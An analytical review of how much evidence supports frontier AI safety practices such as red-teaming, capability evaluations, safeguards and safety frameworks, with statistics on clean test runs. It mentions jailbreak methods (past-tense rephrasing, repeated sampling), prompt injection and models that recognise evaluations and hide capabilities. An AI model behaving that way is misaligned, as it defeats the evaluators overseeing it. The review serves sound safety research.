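# How Much Evidence Supports Common Frontier AI Safety Practices

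## The practices, and what it would take to validate them

Frontier AI safety practices are the tests, documents and release procedures companies use to try to keep frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, from causing serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build these models. Before releasing a model, a company usually has people attack it, tests it for dangerous skills, trains it to refuse certain requests and publishes a document on the results. Companies then release some models to the public in stages. Most of these practices remain voluntary, though the European Union and California have started to write parts of them into law.

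Each practice has a sensible rationale, but showing whether it reduces harm requires evidence. That evidence is hard to get because the harms that worry people most are rare or have not happened yet, and nobody can release the same model into the world twice, once with the practice and once without.

### What companies do

Red-teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, to find harmful or unintended behaviour. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) trace the term to the US military, which had some of its own forces play the enemy in war games. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer-security teams adopted the term for staged break-ins to their own systems. Red-teaming a language model consists largely of writing prompts that might draw out something the model should not produce. The testers vary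 a good deal. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, Anthropic had several hundred untrained crowdworkers try to make a chatbot misbehave, and over 2,000 volunteers attacked models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Gillespie and colleagues report that companies offer red-teaming as proof of their responsibility and that regulators have counted on it as a barrier against harm. They also record the opposing view that it is "security theater".

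Dangerous-capability evaluations test more narrowly for whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology or cyberattacks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for such tests. It considers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and lists nine capabilities to look for, including finding software vulnerabilities, acquiring weapons and spreading copies of itself. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued goals its developer didn't intend. Proponents claim that these evaluations show developers when to delay training, hold back a release or tighten security.

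Sometimes a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer, runs the tests. In an early case, before GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were widely released, ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested whether the models could spread copies of themselves. Third-party evaluators are more independent, but they usually have less access to the model and know less about its design, which is why Shevlane and colleagues thought their tests could not replace the developer's own.

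Safeguards are measures that reduce harmful output. In the main training method, human raters score a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. Other safeguards are filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Any safeguard can fail, so developers layer several. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares this to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together against an infectious disease.

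A model card, or system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, limits and test results. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They were concerned about bias, because commercial face-recognition systems were already in use when they were found to work badly for darker-skinned women. They proposed a one- or two-page record, with error rates broken down by group, to inform users and keep models out of settings they did not suit. The paper included example cards for a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. Companies have since extended the format to cover the safety testing of frontier models. As the original paper warned, a card's accuracy still depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

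A safety framework is a company's published policy on which test results trigger which protections. METR, which evaluates AI models, traces the history of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR introduced the concept in 2023, and a company first piloted it that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publish such policies, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025. The policies are attractive because a company commits itself before it has a finished product and a launch date to protect.

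Staged release, finally, means giving access to a model in steps, starting with few users or weaker versions. The best-known early case is OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented the decision to withhold the full model and publish a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", prompted by worries about malicious use. OpenAI released four sizes over nine months. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the time between stages is for watching what malicious users do and researching possible harms.

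### From a test to less harm

A practice of this kind reduces harm only through four steps: it finds a problem, someone acts on the finding, the action works, and less harm follows. Shevlane and colleagues drew a similar path for evaluations, from test results through risk assessment to decisions about training, release and security, and called it a theory of change. Every step in such a path needs its own evidence. If each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, all four would succeed only about 41% of the time.

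The practices enter this chain at different points. Red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations are ways of looking for problems. In a safety framework, a developer promises how it will act on those problems, and safeguards are a large part of that action. A model card can only work through its readers, who might choose another model or use this one more carefully. Staged release mostly gives the other practices more time to work.

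Suppose a red team gets a model to write out instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen in 30 of 200 attempts, an attack success rate of 15%. That is good evidence that the testing found something, but it doesn't show that the company changed the model or postponed the launch. If the company retrained the model and the same 200 prompts now fail, a reworded prompt may still work. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around safety training. Even a lasting fix might prevent no harm if the people able to use the instructions could have found them in a library.

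Companies' red-teaming tends not to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with the other tools they have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes exercises that end once harmful content appears, with reports that rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search.

### Process, outcomes and stand-ins

Process evidence shows that a company carried out a practice and how thoroughly. For red-teaming, this includes the number of red-teamers, the hours they worked, and their access to the model. Outcome evidence shows that the practice changed harm or a tested proxy for harm. Process evidence is far easier to collect, and it is useful because a practice can't help unless someone carries it out. But even extensive process evidence doesn't show that the practice changed outcomes.

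Most outcome evidence about frontier models concerns surrogate outcomes, which researchers measure because they usually can't test directly for the harm that interests them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of biological risk in its guide to AI safety evaluations. Evaluators can't carry out a biological attack, so they measure whether a model can supply relevant information or shorten the time people need to make a plan.

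Medicine has long used surrogates, both good and bad. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as an accepted one. Lowering it does a patient no immediate good, but trials had amply shown that it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so the makers of a new drug needed only to show that the drug lowered blood pressure. The standard warning is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, described by Lane and Tinker (2017) in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*. Its investigators gave people who had survived a heart attack either a placebo or a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats, expecting that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. The full report on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, covered 1,498 patients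 and found excess cardiac deaths of more than one kind.

The investigators measured the heartbeats correctly, but heartbeats were the wrong measure to rely on. As a surrogate, attack success rate is for now more like those heartbeats than like blood pressure. It may well track harm, but the evidence for that is mostly an argument about mechanism. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* notes that surrogates go unvalidated even in hospitals partly because few datasets contain both the surrogate and the outcome it stands for. The problem is probably worse for AI, because developers hold the test results, while any harms may surface in a police file or a security firm's incident log that doesn't record which model was involved.

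Construct validity is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Batalis (2026) illustrates the problem in *What Did We Actually Measure?* with a geography question. Naming the capital of Laos from memory is different from picking Vientiane out of a list that also has London, Paris and Rome. A multiple-choice biology benchmark provides evidence of the ability to pick answers from a list. Similarly, a model that spots errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed. Running more tests does not necessarily show what is being measured. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that several indicators can agree simply because they share a bias.

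A test has predictive validity if its results forecast what happens outside the test. Evaluation awareness can undermine this, because some models recognize that they are being tested and may then behave better than they would in use. To check predictive validity, researchers need a trusted measure of the outcome they want to forecast, and none exists for some of the most serious risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evidence that AI systems might escape human control, did not assess whether evaluations agree with a validated standard, on the grounds that no such standard exists for the properties under review.

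### Compared with what?

Outcome evidence also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the measure. If reports of misuse fall after a company adds a filter, the filter may be the cause, but misusers may also have moved to another company's model, or the company may have changed how it counts misuse. The usual solution is to randomly assign people or accounts to have the measure or not, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways that even a randomized trial can go wrong with AI, such as people in the control group secretly using a chatbot or the developer updating the model halfway through.

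Uplift trials randomise who has access to a model, so they measure what the model does for the people who use it. This helps researchers judge how dangerous the model is, but it does not show whether testing the model made anyone safer. To find that out, researchers would have to vary the testing itself, for instance by giving one set of models a longer red-team exercise than another and then tracking both sets after deployment.

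Other kinds of study support different conclusions. Statistical theory can show the most that a run of clean tests could rule out, provided its assumptions hold. A controlled experiment can show that changing one thing, such as the instructions to a red team, changes a measured result under laboratory conditions. A randomised trial estimates a causal effect for its participants, model version and task, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against treating a single trial as evidence about AI in general. Measurements on deployed systems come closest to actual harm but often lack a comparison group. Audits of documents provide evidence about process. Surveys record what people believe or are willing to admit, which helps show how companies make decisions but hardly helps show whether those decisions were right.

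### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

The broadest review of this evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. It covers work published before December 2025, and over 100 experts contributed, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They find that many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are supposed to measure, and that no set of tests can anticipate every way a general-purpose system might fail. In one study they cite, language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark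 scores stayed about the same.

According to the report, red-teaming is more flexible than fixed benchmarks because testers can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, and the report cites research that doubts whether red-teaming gives reproducible results. The findings can change with the team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model.

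Safeguards do somewhat better, at least on surrogate outcomes. Developers' own figures show that prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, became less successful across models released between May 2024 and August 2025. It still succeeded fairly often at the end of that period if attackers had ten tries. Bengio and colleagues call content filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that some attacks defeat them. They also say that evidence is limited on how well safeguards work across varied real-world uses, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

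The report calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks "uncertain". Most are recent, few have had outside checks on compliance, and no standard form of external audit exists. There is some sign that developers act on test results. In 2025, several released models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But nobody knows how many attacks, if any, those safeguards prevented, and the report lists the real-world effect of such measures among the open gaps in the evidence.

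## What a test that finds nothing can prove

A red team that finds no failures still provides some evidence that failures are rare. The strength of that evidence is easy to calculate if every prompt is an independent trial with the same chance of failure.

If each prompt has probability p of producing a failure, n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that would still give a clean run 5% of the time, we set (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when reading reports of operations without complications.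 After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only death rates above about 3% with 95% confidence.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces nothing harmful on any of them, the rule of three says, at 95% confidence, that its harm rate could still be as high as 3/520, or about 0.58%, which is some 5,800 harmful outputs in a million similar uses. At the same confidence, ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 clean trials, ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. Higher confidence requires more trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests models on school mathematics, gives an upper bound of 0.00053% for a model with no failures at an evaluation size of one million, compared with 0.0003% under the rule of three.

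The 0.58% is an upper bound rather than an estimate, since the true rate may be zero. The probability that the rate lies below 0.58% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating those beliefs openly, because a bound chosen out of caution can lead to a bad decision later. For example, a company that compared two models with clean records by their upper bounds would favour the one it had tested more.

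### How far a clean result should shift belief

A likelihood ratio shows how much a clean test should change prior belief about a model. Suppose the model's harm rate is either worrying, p_u, or acceptable, p_s. A clean run of n prompts has probability (1 − p_u)^n in the first case and (1 − p_s)^n in the second, so the likelihood ratio is [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n. Multiplying the prior odds that the model has the worrying rate by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio near 0 is very strong evidence that the harm rate is acceptable.

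*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this ratio to work out which claims a test that finds nothing can support. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm that may well gain from some of the conclusions. But the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone with a calculator can check it.

If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 test prompts, that result is 0.77 times as likely with a harm rate of 0.001 as with a rate of 0.0005. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the model had the higher rate should lower it only to 44%. If both rates were ten times as high, the same result would be strong evidence for the lower one. The table applies Kaur's formulas to five pairs of rates, starting from 50% each time.

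| Harm rates compared | Chance of the higher rate after no failures in 520 | After one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 50% | 67% |

For rare harms, a clean result barely changes belief, while a single failure changes it considerably. The two are equally strong evidence when the harm occurs at a rate of about 0.133%, and above that rate the clean result is stronger. Kaur makes this point in reply to critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

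The reply is correct, but it is weaker than it sounds. In the top two rows, even a single failure makes the model look safer. We would expect about five failures in 520 prompts at a 1% rate and between two and three at a 0.5% rate, so a single failure fits the lower rate better. This happens whenever the higher rate is above about 0.267%. Below that, a single failure counts against the model, and a clean result outweighs it only if the higher rate is above 0.133%.

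One reproduced failure also nearly proves that the model can produce the harmful output at all. Passing every prompt, however many there are, is far from proof that it can't, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would usually pass them too.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is safe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. That regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. To reach that ratio when comparing a given harm rate with half that rate, the regulator needs 915 prompts with no failures for a rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass every AdvBench prompt 59% of the time.

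Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a company would need to test each model on roughly 3,700 prompts.

Kaur also argues that below some harm rate no affordable benchmark can help. The argument assumes a limit of 100,000 trials, at which a clean result can't halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 0.0014%. That limit is debatable. Automated graders are cheap enough that OpenAI recently audited about 700,000 items for a single study, and with that many independent trials the threshold would fall to about 0.0002%. A catastrophic failure might still be much rarer than that.

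### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

The same formula works for a team of people who adapt their attacks. The team's chances of getting harmful output from an unsafe model and from a safe one replace the two harm rates. If these chances are 0.9 and 0.1 and the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and a 50% chance that the model is unsafe falls to 10%. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits, where each bit halves the odds. A fixed list of prompts with harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence.

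A team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones succeeds as often against unsafe models as the first team, but five of its separate failed campaigns add up to only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than the first team's single failure. If a team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure to break a model is no evidence that the model is safe. A test's value therefore depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. Attack success rates don't measure this, which is one of several problems with comparing them.

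These numbers are illustrative, and real ones are scarce. To measure how often a team breaks unsafe models, evaluators need a positive control, in this case a model already known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how well their testers do against them. The rate against safe models is harder to measure because someone must first establish that a model is safe. If the model under test recognises the test and hides its capabilities, the positive control will overstate the testers' ability.

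Adaptive testing also changes what counts as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial. For a second trial, someone, preferably a different person, must start from scratch. Kaur considers miscounting trials the most likely way for an evaluator to abuse the framework.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All of these figures assume the trials are independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related responses can carry far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Benchmark writers often turn one template into many prompts, and a model that handles the first will probably handle the rest.

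Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is how strongly results within a family are correlated. With families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent prompts, and the ceiling after a run with no failures would rise from 0.58% to roughly 2%. The correction is approximate, but Kaur notes that more exact methods also raise the ceiling.

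Real benchmarks can be much worse. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions that share a rule are highly correlated (ρ is around 0.9). Its design effect is about 40, which reduces the effective sample to roughly 130 questions and widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. This isn't a safety test, but *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also finds dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that the usual corrections tend to understate the error when a benchmark draws on only two to ten sources.

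Sampling several answers to each prompt creates a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not publish how many of those were harmful, so outsiders can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

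The prompts must also resemble real use. A clean result puts an upper limit on the harm rate for prompts like those in the test, but it puts no limit on the rate in deployment without an argument linking the two. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This is expected, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking anything. It matters more whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with.

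Zhao explains the mismatch with an older distinction from software engineering. Debug testing is meant to find faults, so testers favour hard and suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in use, so each kind of case should be as common in the test as it is in real use. Red-teaming is mostly debug testing. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of use, so the number of faults found was a poor guide to how often the software would fail. Deliberately hard prompts may exaggerate the risk from ordinary users, and may also understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying new approaches.

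OpenAI's 700,000-item audit came much closer to acceptance testing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 for new types of misbehaviour and found none. Before looking at the data, they had stated that finding none would show that no new type occurred in more than about 0.00286% of cases. The rule of three would have given a limit of about 0.0004%. Their limit is higher because they assumed the audit would reliably notice a type only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new types at once. At a rate of 0.00286%, a type would appear about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time.

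This is the most careful clean result among these studies, but it depends on the audit having caught every type of misbehaviour that appeared ten times. There is little evidence that it did. In a retrospective check, the method caught the one new misbehaviour known from earlier releases, but that misbehaviour was fairly common. The conversations also excluded business accounts, use through OpenAI's programming interface and anything with a file attached. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

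Using real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the material from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations.

Finally, a person or model must judge which outputs are harmful, and any mistakes distort the measured harm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the share of outputs a judge flags as θ times its detection rate plus (1 − θ) times its false alarm rate, where θ is the true harm rate. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm but misses half of all harmful outputs. If it flags nothing across 520 prompts, the test rules out only harm rates above about 1.15%, twice the ceiling with a perfect judge.

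False alarms matter more when harm is rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. If one output in a thousand is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured harm rate will be about 1.1%, and about ten in eleven flags will be wrong.

Bad judges are a practical problem. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a simple detector that searched for set phrases labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A language model used as the judge agreed well with a human, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that such judges become unreliable when the attack or the model under test changes, as happens in red-teaming. Kaur's results hold for any fixed scoring rule, provided that the harm rate means the rate under that rule. A clean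 result under a lax rule may therefore be valid but weak evidence of safety. It also applies only to the version tested, and Zhao notes that changing the model, its instructions or its filters can make earlier evidence obsolete.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If three million trials are too many, researchers can try to extrapolate from fewer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, starts from the fact that a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A prompt that usually draws a refusal might draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It distinguishes a prompt that nearly drew a harmful answer from one that had no chance of doing so, even when both drew refusals.

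The method estimates this probability for every prompt in a small test, takes the ten highest and fits a line to how they grow with the number of prompts. The growth is close to a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale, as expected from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. Extending the line forecasts the probability for the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, including smaller tests, 72% were that close. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But the average error was about 50-fold. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. These errors were mostly in very small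 probabilities, which the method is meant to forecast.

Most of these experiments also measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. No forecast extended beyond a thousand times the size of the test, and all assumed that future prompts would come from the same source, which isn't true when attackers learn from their failures.

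In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) directly estimated how often a model gives any harmful answer, rather than the fixed sentence. They first showed that testing one answer per prompt can mislead. Given 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around its training, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% when it answered each request once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful response.

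To avoid so much sampling, researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The brute-force check used 10,000 samples per request, so it can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000.

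Harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million. Under the worst of 25 rewordings, it was 19%. A clean result on one phrasing may therefore be very weak evidence about another, which also limits forecasts built on a narrow set of prompts. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst cases among unseen prompts fairly well, but those prompts were rewordings of the same requests. Their method also needs access to the model's internals, and they tried it only on fairly small open models.

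In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that requires only sending prompts and reading replies, so they could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They search in stages, each concentrating on prompts that produced more extreme behaviour than the last, and multiply the stages' probabilities together. This can take as few as 200 evaluations. So far they have measured only runaway length and repetition, on artificially generated prompts, and they say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

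All of these methods are harder to check for rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes better ways to score estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, a range where finding the true probability by ordinary sampling takes too much computation.

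## Experiments on red-teaming

Researchers could test whether red-teaming finds problems reliably by having two similar teams separately test the same model for the same amount of time, then comparing what they find. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with human teams. Researchers have instead varied one part of an exercise, such as the instructions, the testers or the judge, and measured how much the results changed.

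### Changing the instructions

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a red team's instructions affects its success in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Some instructions said little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and defined every category of it. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may therefore have very little in common.

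The experiment started with five sets of instructions written for human red-teamers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. The physical-harm versions, for example, named physical harm in general, loss of life, or loss of life with emphasis on a particular poison. The same model then followed each set to write 100 attacks and used them against five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Some attempts failed for technical reasons, and a second AI model judged which of the remaining 20,812 had succeeded.

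| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of specificity depended on the type of harm. As the instructions became more specific, the attack success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm and from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, 13.9% of the broad physical-harm attacks succeeded but only about 5% of the more specific ones did, probably because naming a severe harm triggered refusals.

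Whether short or long instructions work better is also unsettled. Long ones did slightly better in the raw figures, but short ones did better after Feffer and colleagues adjusted for the other features.

All four features were statistically significant, but many of the 20,812 attempts were related, which weakens the evidence. There were only 45 instruction sets, and each set's 100 starting prompts went to all five targets. The statistical analysis accounted for the target, the kind of harm and the original template, but not for the individual instruction set or starting prompt. The most specific level also had only one example of each kind of harm, so the effect of being specific is hard to separate from the effect of the example chosen.

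The results for examples and definitions are even weaker. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but examples were a fixed part of some templates. With five templates, the ones with examples could easily have been better for some other reason. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on examples, definitions and length is observational.

On average, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. From a starting rate of 17%, those shifts would raise the success rate to about 20% and 21%. Both averages are rough because they cover only three kinds of harm and five targets, but a small difference between two models' success rates could easily come from what their red teams were told to look for. The instructions, the kind of harm and the target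 together explained only about 10% of the variation in success.

The main patterns held when the researchers used an unnamed frontier model as the attacker and then as a target. But every attacker in the experiment was an AI model, so any conclusion about human teams is an inference. Language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording, and people can ask an organiser what the instructions mean. Decades of psychology experiments have found that people do respond to how a task is framed, but the size of the effect on human red-teamers is unknown. The experiment also counted successful attempts, a number that a team could raise by finding the same problem repeatedly.

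### Changing the people

An earlier study, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), did use human testers. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. A program wrote each tester's instructions by filling in a template at random. The instructions specified which safety rule to get the model to break, how aggressive to be, what type of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to target.

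Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders carried out the rest. The two groups' success rates did not differ significantly. Group membership made more difference to how people judged the results. Judges from the targeted group said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Agreement between judges across all the rules was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

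Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of different exercises. They took up to 4,000 conversations each from their own study, STAR, an Anthropic exercise with crowdworkers and the DEF CON event, and grouped them by topic. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of Anthropic's conversations and about 1% of the other two sets. The largest topic in STAR, bias about gender and race, made up 25% of its conversations, 4% of Anthropic's and 1% of DEF CON's. The exercises had different instructions and tested different models, so differences between the testers can't fully explain the gap. The counts also include attempts that failed. The exercises with open-ended instructions clustered around different topics from STAR's, but they didn't cover the whole range of risks either.

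The researchers included 3,165 conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a bad response. About 30% of these concerned advice and recommendations, compared with under 1% of the red-team conversations. Many of the flagged responses may have been merely unhelpful, but red teams that aim at dramatic failures could still miss much of what goes wrong in everyday use.

Some researchers recruit people with direct experience of a harm in the hope that they will notice what others miss. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. The participants used their experiences to devise tests, and reported both stress and a greater sense of agency. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that the participants found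 anything outsiders would have missed.

Results can vary from run to run even when the attacker stays the same. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), AI models repeatedly attacked the same vulnerable software. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of runs and Claude in 61%. Claude's rate was lower partly because its service was sometimes overloaded. The paper recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of attacker and target. Attacking ordinary software is only an analogy for red-teaming a language model, but a single run would be a poor guide in either case.

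### When success rates can be compared

Companies and researchers often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for comparing these rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence) and measure them accurately (measurement validity). They liken the comparisons in red-teaming studies to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which nobody would do.

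One published study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The researchers generated 392 answers to each harmful request with the new method and judged the most harmful-looking one, but they generated only one answer with the older method. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a request harmfully each time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, even though the model is no less safe on the last try than on the first.

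Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often requests succeed through repetition alone. An earlier study had put 160 requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B once each, with no attack, and reported a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova's team put the same requests to the same model 50 times each, with its answers set to vary more, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. The best of the earlier study's 17 attack methods had a success rate of 88%. The two studies used different judges, so these rates aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent success of attack methods may come from repeated attempts.

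Both ways of counting can be useful. A rate for one try is more relevant to someone who asks once, and a rate for 50 tries to a determined attacker. A report can mislead readers if it gives a rate without the number of tries, or compares rates based on different numbers of tries.

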